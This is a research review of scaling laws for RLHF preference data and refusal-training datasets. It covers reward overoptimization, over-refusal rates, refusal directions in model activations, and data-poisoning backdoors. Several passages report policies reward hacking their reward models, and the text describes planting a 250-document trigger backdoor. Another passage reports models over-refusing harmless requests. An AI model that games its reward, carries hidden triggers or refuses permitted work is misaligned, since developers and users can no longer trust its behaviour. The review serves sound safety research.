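They tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000 raised M from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score. The table shows how well four curves fitted the results for ten versions of the smallest proxy.

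| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The square root of log M also fitted best for the larger proxies. When the team added random noise to the labels, changing about a third of them, the fits were slightly worse, and plain log M fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy.

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they barely distinguish log M from √(log M). The difference would matter for a much larger dataset. Another 500-fold increase in data would add as much as the last one did if gains follow log M, but only about three quarters as much if they follow √(log M).

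### What 500 times more data buys

If every comparison is informative about every prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, the upper bound with 600 comparisons is √(2 log 1,201), or 3.77 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons it is √(2 log 600,001), or 5.16, so 500 times more data raises the bound by about 37%. The next table continues the sequence and compares it with a power law that has the refitted pretraining exponent of 0.366.

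| Comparisons | Upper bound on the gain, in standard deviations | Reducible error left under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 100% |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 10% |
| 150 million | 6.25 | 1% |

The two columns measure different things. The power law with a floor describes an error that shrinks towards a limit, with each 500-fold increase in data removing 90% of the remaining gap. The bound describes a gain that has no limit but grows extremely slowly. Doubling the bound from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons.

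The experiment does not confirm the 37% figure. Each fitted curve had a free starting level and slope, so the fits tested only the curve's shape. Best-of-8,192 also corresponds to a K of only about 8, so with p = 1 the bound would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, but the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000. For the bound to rise over the whole range, p would have to be about 0.005 or less. At p = 0.005, the bound roughly doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

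The experiment also doesn't rule out every power law. Aouad and colleagues tried powers of 1 and ½, but a power of 0.05 gives a rise of 36% over this range, almost the same as the bound's. They did not fit a curve that levels off at a ceiling, the shape we would expect from pretraining.

A ceiling is plausible because many requests have a best possible response, or close to one, whereas the normal distribution in the proof has no upper limit. A policy that already solves a maths problem correctly or clearly declines to help with a bomb has little room to improve. In the four prompts that the team examined, the gold scores were not normally distributed, and bad responses were further from the average than good ones.

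The theory also leaves out rare but extreme errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied "heavy-tailed" errors, whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. They proved that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average score from the reward model while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it.

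Suppose one response in a trillion gets a score that is too high by a million. A policy that gives that kind of response once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 10. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015, so a limit on KL would not prevent this. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have heavy tails, but they expect future ones might.

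The proxies in the data-scaling experiment were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. The effect of more data depended on model size in the forum-vote experiment, so the data-scaling law may not hold for larger models. No human labelled the data, and the team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The team also used gold scores to find each peak. A developer without a gold model would not know exactly where to stop, and would often get less than the peak gain.

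Still, the law suggests that K should grow with log M, so ten times more comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. If a developer collects more data but keeps the old limit, the policy may not improve. Raising K without new data risks overoptimization.

### More prompts are not more preferences

Results look less encouraging when the policy is trained with reinforcement learning. In 2024, Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9 billion to about 200 billion parameters. As the policies trained on more than 200,000 prompts, their reward scores rose throughout, but their results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

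Their policies also gained only part of the benefit the reward model could provide. Results improved much more when the reward model picked the best of several responses than when the team trained a policy on the same number of responses per prompt. Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one.

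Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) had even less success with more prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they added 5 million new prompts to an existing million and saw no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and on about 90% of the new prompts it scored the policy's response higher. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored highly through reward hacking.

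They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, where the policy had more left to learn and hacking was less common. Training on these and the original million prompts improved the results, but performance fell noticeably when they kept 20% or 50% instead.

How long test scores kept rising also depended on the type of reward. On tasks that a program could check, for example by running code, scores rose throughout training. On tasks where a reward model compared responses with known correct answers, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where the reward model had no correct answer to compare with, scores started to fall after about step 2,100.

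In 2026, *CacheRL* reported a similar result for models that learn to use software tools. Increasing the number of prompts from 1,527 to 44,449 stopped performance from declining during training, but reinforcement learning still brought no lasting improvement over supervised fine-tuning. *CacheRL* attributes the lack of lasting improvement mainly to the quality of the reward.

These three studies varied the prompts used to train the policy, whereas Gao and Aouad varied the comparisons used to train the reward model, which explains much of the apparent conflict. A new prompt gives the reward model another response to score, but it adds no information about what people prefer. If the reward model stays the same, so does M, and Aouad and colleagues' law predicts a limit however many prompts the policy is trained on.

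The most direct test of more preference data is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with up to 200,000 choices between responses, each on a different prompt, and measured how often the trained policy's response would beat the starting policy's. In the standard offline method, the starting policy writes all the responses in advance, and the reward model is finished before the policy's training begins. In their online method, the current policy writes the responses, and both the policy and the reward model are updated after every 64 choices. An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty helps select which responses to compare.

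The online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000. Extrapolating, the team expects this advantage to grow to a thousandfold, with a million online choices matching a billion offline ones. If it does, how a developer collects preferences affects how quickly the policy improves with more data, as well as how well it performs with little data.

This contradicts the idea that RLHF in general stops improving with more data, at least for simulated preferences. It is compatible with the square-root law, whose proof assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to decide which pairs to compare next. But the forecast is for a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as in the largest experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both generated the choices and evaluated the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's errors would look like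 an improvement.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this is true, a developer could predict the benefit of more preference data from the reward model's test results alone. Later experiments suggest that this works for best-of-n sampling but often fails for reinforcement learning.

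In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared 113 reward models on a new benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the picks at 0.87. The team also used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies.

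A mismatch between the reward model and the policy hurt results more than a low benchmark score did. When the two started from different models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Results also fell when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Preference data that improves one developer's policy may therefore do much less for another's, even if the reward model scores well on a benchmark.

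In one experiment, the more accurate reward models usually produced worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges of short stories, some giving a verdict immediately and others reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak score from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge.

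The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Comparing two versions of the same judge avoids this problem. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

The gold judge gave immediate verdicts, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger model compare the stories, it chose those from the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, the policy with the best gold score also began 94% of its stories with the same line, an obvious defect that the score did not reflect.

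A judge can also pick the better answer for the wrong reason, such as its length. Its verdict counts as accurate, but a policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write longer answers. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges' verdicts only weakly predicted how well the resulting policies performed. On one benchmark, a measure that also considered the judges' stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance.

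Making reward models larger has improved policies more consistently than making them more accurate. In the story experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge, so gains continued well past the policy's own size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained better policies than a 7-billion one, which tended to reward longer responses. Hou and colleagues found a modest benefit that depended on the task. The average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 50.7 before RLHF, 52.3 with a 9-billion reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion one. On a test of general preferences, however, the smaller reward model trained the better policy, possibly because the larger one had learned more of the noise in the labels.

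## How many examples does it take to teach a model to refuse?

A few hundred examples have been enough to clearly change how models answer obviously harmful requests, whereas training on millions of forum votes did not make some reward models any better at judging harmlessness. The point at which more examples stop helping depends on how hard the test is, what else is in the training data and how the model behaved before refusal training.

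### A few hundred refusals

The best-known early measurement is in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,000 general instructions with responses. The models learned to follow instructions whatever their content, and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the 20,000 instructions. Each example paired a request from someone who had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer with a safe response written by GPT-3.5, in most cases a refusal.

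Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. So few may be enough because fine-tuning activates a behaviour the model can already produce. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Examples phrased as questions did less to stop models from following harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions. The tests used only direct requests, without the disguises that determined users try, and did not cover whether larger models need more or fewer examples.

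Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) reused these examples in *SafeMERGE*, a study of how to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. They took four chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained each on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 safety examples, either alone or mixed into data for another task. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm benchmark that two of the models complied with.

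| Safety examples | Llama-3.1, alone | Llama-3.1, mixed with maths | Qwen-2, alone | Qwen-2, mixed with maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 14.4 | 6.8 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| 2,500 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 13.7 |

When the safety examples were the only training data, all four models did worse with 2,500 than with 1,000. The difference for the two Llama models is small enough to be due to chance. For the two Qwen models it is harder to dismiss because it also appears on a second benchmark, where Qwen-2's rate rose from 3.0% to 6.9%. When the same examples were mixed into maths data, adding more kept reducing harm up to 2,500, so the extra examples are probably not bad in themselves. The models trained only on safety data went through it ten times and may have learned its particular requests too closely, but the team did not test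 this.

### From 100 pairs to 63,000

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, covered a much wider range of dataset sizes. They used DPO to train a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 to 63,094 preference pairs from a public safety dataset. They also made a filtered set of 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. In the rest of the dataset, both responses may be safe or both unsafe, and the label marks only which is better.

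The test put harmful requests inside a prompt that discourages refusal. An AI judge counted a response as harmful only if it gave usable help, and agreed with a human reviewer on 98.6% of 624 responses. Before the DPO training, 34.9% of the model's responses were harmful.

| Preference pairs | Original data, % | Filtered data, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
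| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2 | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | – |

Guan and colleagues fitted no formula to these results, but a simple calculation shows that the results for the original data fall roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. From 1,000 pairs upward, each doubling lowers the result by about 3.6 percentage points, and a line with that slope stays within 2 points of every result. A power law through the first and last of these results misses others by up to 5 points, and adding a floor increases the error. The line reaches zero at a little over 400,000 pairs, so the pattern must end before then.

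Filtering helped more as the dataset grew. It took about 1,400 original pairs to match 500 filtered ones, and nearly 40,000 to match 2,000. Filtering also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose harmful-compliance rate was 12.5% after training on all the original pairs and zero after training on the 5,406 filtered ones.

Both curves may start flat because of too little training rather than too little data. Each run went through its data twice in batches of 256, so 100 pairs gave the model only about two updates, while 63,094 gave it nearly 500. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not separate the amount of data from the amount of training. This doesn't affect the comparison between original and filtered pairs, because runs with equal numbers of pairs got equal amounts of training. Another of their results suggests that a model can learn more from a small dataset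 than it did with DPO. They tested a method that shifts the model's internal activations as it writes, without changing its weights. With 200 filtered pairs, this method lowered the rate to 27.4%, while DPO left it at 33.5%.

DPO can also fail with far more data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach refusal to a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters. One drew on a collection of about 28,400 pairs. In another, the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

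This is possible because DPO compares the probabilities of two given responses. If training raises the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, the refusal becomes much more likely relative to the harmful answer and the training loss falls sharply, but the model will still almost never refuse when it generates its own response. The Portuguese model started out complying with nearly every harmful request, while the model that Guan and colleagues trained already refused most direct ones. Guan and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times as high as in the failed attempt. The number of pairs a model needs depends on both how often it refuses before training and the learning rate.

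### Does the unsafe share follow a power law?

*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results at seven data sizes for a model that takes images as well as text. Its dataset has 53,101 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected response. About two fifths of the examples are in pairs that share a question but have different images, only one of which makes the request harmful. For instance, a question about how to set up some equipment may be harmless with one picture and dangerous with another.

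The team's safety score is the share of responses to harmful requests that an AI judge rates as harmless, averaged over eight benchmarks. It rose from 87.90% with 1,000 examples to 95.85% with 20,000 and 96.89% with the full set. The unsafe share therefore fell from 12.1% to 4.15% and then to 3.11%.

Wu and colleagues did not fit a curve, but their numbers allow a rough one. If the unsafe share follows a power law without a floor, the exponent between 1,000 and 20,000 examples is

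log(12.10 / 4.15) / log(20,000 / 1,000) = 0.36

The table compares the measured shares with this power law and with logarithmic growth through the same two points. All values are percentages.

| Examples | Unsafe share, measured | Power law | Logarithmic growth | Over-refusal, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
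| 20,000 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 30,000 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 50,000 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 53,101 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

The exponent of 0.36 is probably close to the refitted pretraining exponent of 0.366 only by coincidence, because it depends heavily on which points are used. It is 0.25 between 1,000 and 10,000 examples and 0.67 between 10,000 and 30,000. As in pretraining, it also depends on the floor. If more data of this kind cannot reduce the unsafe share below a floor of 3%, the exponent between 1,000 and 20,000 examples rises to 0.69.

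Neither curve fits all the results. The logarithmic curve fits better up to 30,000 examples but then predicts far too much improvement. The power law predicts the final value well but misses by almost 2 points at 5,000. It also predicts only a small drop after 20,000, so the flattening is not strong evidence of a floor. The measured share was slightly higher at 50,000 than at 30,000, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are mostly noise.

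The first column also leaves out earlier safety training. Before this experiment, the team had fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples from the same dataset, which raised its safety score from 71.5% to 87.1%. The first 1,000 preference examples then added less than one percentage point. The curve therefore shows what preference training adds to a model that has already learned a good deal about refusing.

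The average also doesn't show where the remaining failures are concentrated. With the full dataset, the unsafe share was 15% on JailbreaKV, a benchmark of requests designed to get around safety training, and averaged 1.4% on the other seven benchmarks. JailbreaKV alone accounts for 60% of the remaining average. A developer who saw only the average could miss that the model still failed often on these requests.

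In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found earlier saturation in a more specialised setting. They trained a model that reads text and molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds, using three kinds of examples: requests for dangerous procedures, permissible questions about hazardous molecules, and ordinary chemistry tasks. The attack success rate fell as the dataset grew and began to level off at around 2,000 examples, only some of which were refusals. The largest dataset tested had 3,052 examples.

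When trained on all the examples, the model attempted 2% of the harmful requests that came with a molecular graph, down from 92%, so it had little room left to improve on this test. But the plateau only applies to the kinds of input covered in training. When trained on text alone, the model attempted 13% of harmful requests without a graph and 94% of those with one.

### What refusals cost

A model trained on safety data that contains only harmful requests and refusals can learn to refuse based on alarming words alone. If every request that mentions killing ends in a refusal, the model may also refuse a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 harmless prompts that looked harmful. The model refused more of these prompts as they added safety examples to its training data, and with 2,000 examples it refused more than half. They suspect that their data had too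 few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

After training on all 5,406 filtered pairs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters fulfilled only 0.3% of harmful requests, but its over-refusal rate also rose, from 47.6% to 69.2%. The over-refusal rate of the Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell slightly, to 8.8%.

Over-refusal does not always keep rising with more data. In the image experiment, it more than doubled between 1,000 and 20,000 examples, then fell by almost a third with the full dataset. Nearly half of that dataset consists of harmless requests with helpful responses. The model may have first become more cautious in general, then needed more examples to learn where caution was unnecessary.

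Over-refusal can also rise on one test while falling on another. As the chemistry dataset grew, the model refused fewer permissible questions about hazardous molecules but more ordinary requests for procedures. When trained on all the text and graph data, it refused 1% of those questions and 11% to 16% of the ordinary requests, up from none before training.

To compare small and large safety datasets, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on random samples of 2,400 examples from three existing datasets, and on each dataset in full, in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core contain only safety data, while WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the average unsafe and over-refusal rates for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B.

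| Training data | Unsafe, % | Over-refusal, % |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 examples | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.8 | 40.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 examples | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 examples | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| The team's own mix, 2,400 examples | 9.7 | 15.9 |

More data from the two TRIDENT sets made this model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A hundred times more WildJailbreak data reduced over-refusal and left safety almost unchanged. In the other model, which is based on Llama, the full WildJailbreak set improved both measures, and the full Edge set slightly reduced over-refusal.

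The team's own dataset has 1,200 harmful requests, chosen to cover many kinds of risk, and 1,200 harmless requests that resemble them. It got the best overall score on both models, but that score gives equal weight to safety and to answering harmless requests. Training Qwen3.5-9B on this dataset led to an unsafe rate about three and a half times as high as training it on the full Edge set.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common real harmful requests are and how much damage they can do. Suppose a service gets a million sensitive-looking requests, of which 1% are harmful, and the benchmark rates apply. A model trained on the team's mix would refuse about 240,000 fewer harmless requests than one trained on the full Edge set, but it would also give about 700 more harmful responses. That might be acceptable if those responses were insults, but not if they helped someone make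 a biological weapon.

### The same refusals in a different mixture

Adding safety examples to a fixed set of instructions increases both their number and their share of the training data. When Bianchi and colleagues went from 100 safety examples to 2,000, the share rose from 0.5% to 9%, so their experiment cannot show whether the number or the share caused the over-refusal.

Menezes and colleagues found this problem by accident. After DPO failed, they turned to supervised fine-tuning and increased the number of harmful requests in their data from 50 to 465, from which they built 1,539 refusals. They kept 200 general examples, whose share of the data fell from about 49% to 11%. The model then refused all 16 harmful test requests, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. Increasing the general examples to 1,700, with the same refusals, reduced over-refusal to 23.5%.

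They then ran a controlled comparison, training six models on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful responses to benign requests, with general data making up between 10% and 60% of the mixture. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 8.8% with 40% and 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The models trained on mixtures with up to 30% general data refused all 16 harmful test requests, and those with more refused 14 or 15.

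The tests were small. The fall in over-refusal from 11 refused prompts to 2 is probably real, but the later rise was only two prompts and may well be chance, as may the one or two harmful requests the models complied with. General data was also added to a fixed set of examples, so the model with the largest share of general data trained on more than twice as many examples as the one with the smallest. Even so, over-refusal varied about fivefold while the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same, so the number of safety examples cannot predict over-refusal unless the rest of the mixture is known.

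The team then tested a model with a general share of 48% on more requests. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The researchers read the six responses to harmful requests that their software had not recognised as refusals and found only one real safety failure. About 1,500 refusals were enough to teach a small model to refuse direct harmful requests, provided that it also saw a similar amount of ordinary data.

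### Later training on harmless data

The mixture also matters after refusal training, because developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose. Guan and colleagues trained three chat models on the 5,406 filtered pairs, then fine-tuned them on 20,000 harmless general instructions with no safety data. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack, one using role-play and one discouraging refusals. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

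| Measure | After DPO | After later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, role-play | 2.7 | 43.6 |
| Harmful compliance, discouraged refusals | 1.7 | 14.9 |
| Over-refusal | 27.7 | 17.5 |

The same fine-tuning also weakened models that had not gone through DPO, and they ended up less safe on both attacks than the models that had, so some of the benefit of DPO remained. But the averages combine very different results. Under the role-play attack, the harmful-compliance rate rose from zero to 2.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.7% to 86.9% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. More than 5,000 well-chosen pairs gave the Qwen model almost no lasting protection against that attack.

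Including refusals in later fine-tuning data can prevent much of this loss. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, fine-tuning a Llama-3.1 model on maths alone raised its harmful-compliance rate from 11.3% to 28.3%. Adding 2,500 safety examples to the maths data held the rate to 12.5% and lowered the model's maths score by less than a point.

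## Why can so few examples change behaviour, and does the change last?

A few hundred refusals can be enough to change a model's behaviour, usually explained by the model already having most of the abilities it needs. Pretraining text contains crime reports, safety warnings and people declining requests, so a pretrained model can often recognise a harmful request and can write a refusal. Fine-tuning mainly has to make refusal the usual response to harmful requests. This explanation fits much of the evidence on small datasets, but it also suggests that later training could undo the change just as easily.

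### Selecting a response the model can already produce

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the training that turns it into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. On 43% of 300 test prompts, human judges liked the model's answers at least as much as GPT-4's. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

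Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The 13 examples therefore helped considerably with easy cases, although some of the model's caution may have come from the other 987.

Safety datasets for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have also shrunk. The early SafeChain dataset had 40,000 examples, while the later DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT have about 1,000 each. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on just 10 examples from each of these three smaller datasets. Before this training, the model gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful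 requests, averaged over three benchmarks, and answered every harmless request that looked harmful. The table shows both measures after training, in percent.

| Dataset | Safe responses, 10 examples | Safe responses, about 1,000 | Harmless requests answered, 10 examples | Harmless requests answered, about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3 | 99.5 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 30.2 | 49.2 |
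| R1-ACT | 88.4 | 98.4 | 43.8 | 81.2 |

The R1-ACT results show most clearly that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse, but not to teach it which requests it should answer. All ten requests were harmful, whereas the full dataset also includes examples in which the model reasons that a request is harmless.

The 10 examples may have revived safety training that the model already had. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that scored 82.8% on the same safety benchmarks, and further training on reasoning then weakened its refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides. Safety training can also weaken reasoning, which gives developers a reason to keep these datasets small regardless of how fast safety saturates. Training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples cut the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 57.8%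 to 18.5%.

### Refusal inside the model

Experiments on models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, also support the activation explanation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in several chat models. The difference gave one direction per model, a fixed pattern in which many activations rise and fall together. Models that had refused nearly all harmful instructions began to comply when the researchers removed this pattern, and refused harmless instructions too when they added it.

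If one internal signal largely controls refusal, fine-tuning only has to change how strongly harmful requests trigger it. Training examples of refusals about weapons, fraud and harassment would then all move the model's weights in a similar direction, so examples on one topic would also help the model learn to refuse requests on the others.

Later work complicates this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them leads to much the same tradeoff between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, stops it from refusing. The activation explanation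 depends on this separation, which lets training change the response without teaching the model what harm is. But chat models have already had safety training, so experiments on them cannot show how much of this structure came from pretraining.

### Where more examples still help

The superficial alignment hypothesis is less well supported for skills with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Accuracy rose as a power law in the number of examples. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

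They also found a weakness in how *LIMA* measured success. A Llama model fine-tuned on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, while one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. Yet an AI judge preferred the *LIMA* model's chatbot-style responses to the maths model's 84.4% of the time.

The power law in this study describes a rising score, not an error falling towards a floor, so its exponent is not comparable with the pretraining exponent of 0.366. Each curve is also based on only about six dataset sizes, so it is hard to rule out the logarithmic growth that earlier work found on school maths problems.

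*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It estimates how short a computer program can be and still bring a given model up to a given score, counting any training data or new weights in the program's length. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the length of a paragraph, raised a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters from below 30% to 72.2% on school maths. Reaching 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits. For a smaller model, the score stopped rising only when programs reached about 6 gigabytes. These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist, but they suggest that a little information can produce most of the gain, while the rest takes far more.

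Their experiments did not cover refusal, but the same reasoning applies. Choosing one of 1,000 response styles that a model already has takes about 10 bits of information. Settling 1,000 borderline requests takes up to 1,000 bits if each needs its own yes-or-no decision that the model cannot infer from what it already knows. Refusal of plainly harmful requests should therefore stop improving early, while the model's grasp of the finer points of a safety policy should keep improving with more data.

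A small dataset can also teach the wrong rule. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The safety responses began with a stock apology and then gave reasons for refusing. After this training, a Llama-based model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and answered only 39% of the harmless requests on a test of over-refusal. When the researchers removed the apologies from the training data but kept the reasons, the model answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

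*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces unnecessary refusals to harmless wording in the harmful training requests. One model learned to refuse requests such as how to legally retrieve documents from a filing cabinet. It refused less often as the wording of requests moved further from the training data. These results weaken the simplest form of the activation explanation. Even if a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, fine-tuning may tie refusal to a phrase that happens to appear in the harmful ones.

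### What 250 poisoned documents show

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, provides some of the clearest evidence that a fixed number of examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw about 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

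During fine-tuning, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This counts against the idea that safety data must always grow in proportion to pretraining data to stay effective.

A triggered behaviour is unusually easy to preserve because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely trains the model to respond differently. A wanted behaviour such as honesty has no single trigger and has to appear in situations that ordinary data also covers, often with examples that encourage the opposite. In Menezes and colleagues' experiments, for example, over-refusal depended heavily on the amount of general data. The test for poisoning also used the trigger from training, whereas good conduct has to carry over to new situations. Souly and colleagues leave open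 whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

Clean data can even strengthen a triggered behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 examples meant to pass on the harmless trait of answering in German when a certain name appeared in the prompt. Training on these examples alone had no effect, however long it ran. After the team added 100,000 similar but clean examples, without the name or the trait, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the others. The model probably needed the clean examples to learn that the name mattered, because they showed what happens without it.

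This kind of contrast could be a problem for developers. If every safety example shares a format that ordinary examples lack, more ordinary data may teach the model to behave well only in that format. Nobody has shown this for refusals, but the possibility is a reason to make safety examples resemble normal use.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Refusals can fade even when later training data contains nothing harmful. In DPO-trained models, for example, compliance under role-play rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more refusal training prevents this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained two chat models on 256 or 10,000 extra refusals, and both models then refused every request in a benchmark of harmful requests. Without the extra refusals, the models complied with 6% to 7%. The team then fine-tuned all versions on 100 harmless instructions,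 either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version complied with afterward.

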